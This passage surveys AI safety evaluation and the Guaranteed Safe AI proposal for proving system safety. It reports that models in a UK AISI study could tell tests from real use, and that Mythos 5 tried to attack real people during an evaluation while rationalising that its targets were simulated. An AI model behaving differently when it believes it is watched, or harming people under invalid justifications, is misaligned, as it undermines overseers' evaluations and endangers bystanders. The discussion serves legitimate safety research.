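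In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but the models could distinguish tests from real use. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how the models behave in real use than it would be if they could not tell the difference.

A failure remains informative even if the model believed it was being tested. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important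 evidence of a failure, regardless of whether the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

A proof over all inputs would avoid the problem, because it would cover real use as well as tests. BEAVER's bounds cover every response, including rare ones, but only for one prompt. If that prompt looks like a test, the bounds describe how the model behaves in a test.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

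In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose making proofs central to AI safety. The approaches they describe have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous.

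One objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for a general-purpose system. Equations can describe a drone's flight, but a chatbot affects the world through what people do with its answers. If the model leaves out something important, a valid proof can give false confidence. Supporters can reply that the model can be an over-approximation, which allows everything its designers cannot rule out and doesn't have to predict events exactly. They can add that a monitor can switch the system to a simple backup when measurements leave the range the model covers.

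This reply is convincing for machines with well-understood physics and a safe backup, but less convincing for conversations. A world model that allows every possible human reaction to a piece of advice includes harmful ones, so the verifier could never prove the advice safe. Ruling out some reactions would require a reliable theory of how people behave.

Another objection is that "do no harm" has no formal definition and a classifier is only a substitute for one. Supporters can answer that many valuable requirements don't mention harm, such as voltage limits in a power grid or the rule that approval comes before payment. Language models could also draft formal rules for people to review. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could translate written policies into Agent-C's language.

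Wang and colleagues showed the risk of relying on such drafts when they had OpenAI's o1 model write safety rules for robots. About 96% of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions. Newer models probably do better than o1, which dates from 2024. Still, the verifier checks only the rules it is given, so a missing rule causes no error message. Reviewers have to notice the omission themselves, which is harder than checking a written rule.

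The size of current models is another obstacle, but developers may not need to verify the model itself. If the model designs a small controller or writes a program, a verifier can check the controller or program instead. This could work for a flight controller, because engineers can write down its requirements. It does not help when the model gives advice to a person, because the verifier would again need an exact definition of harmful advice.
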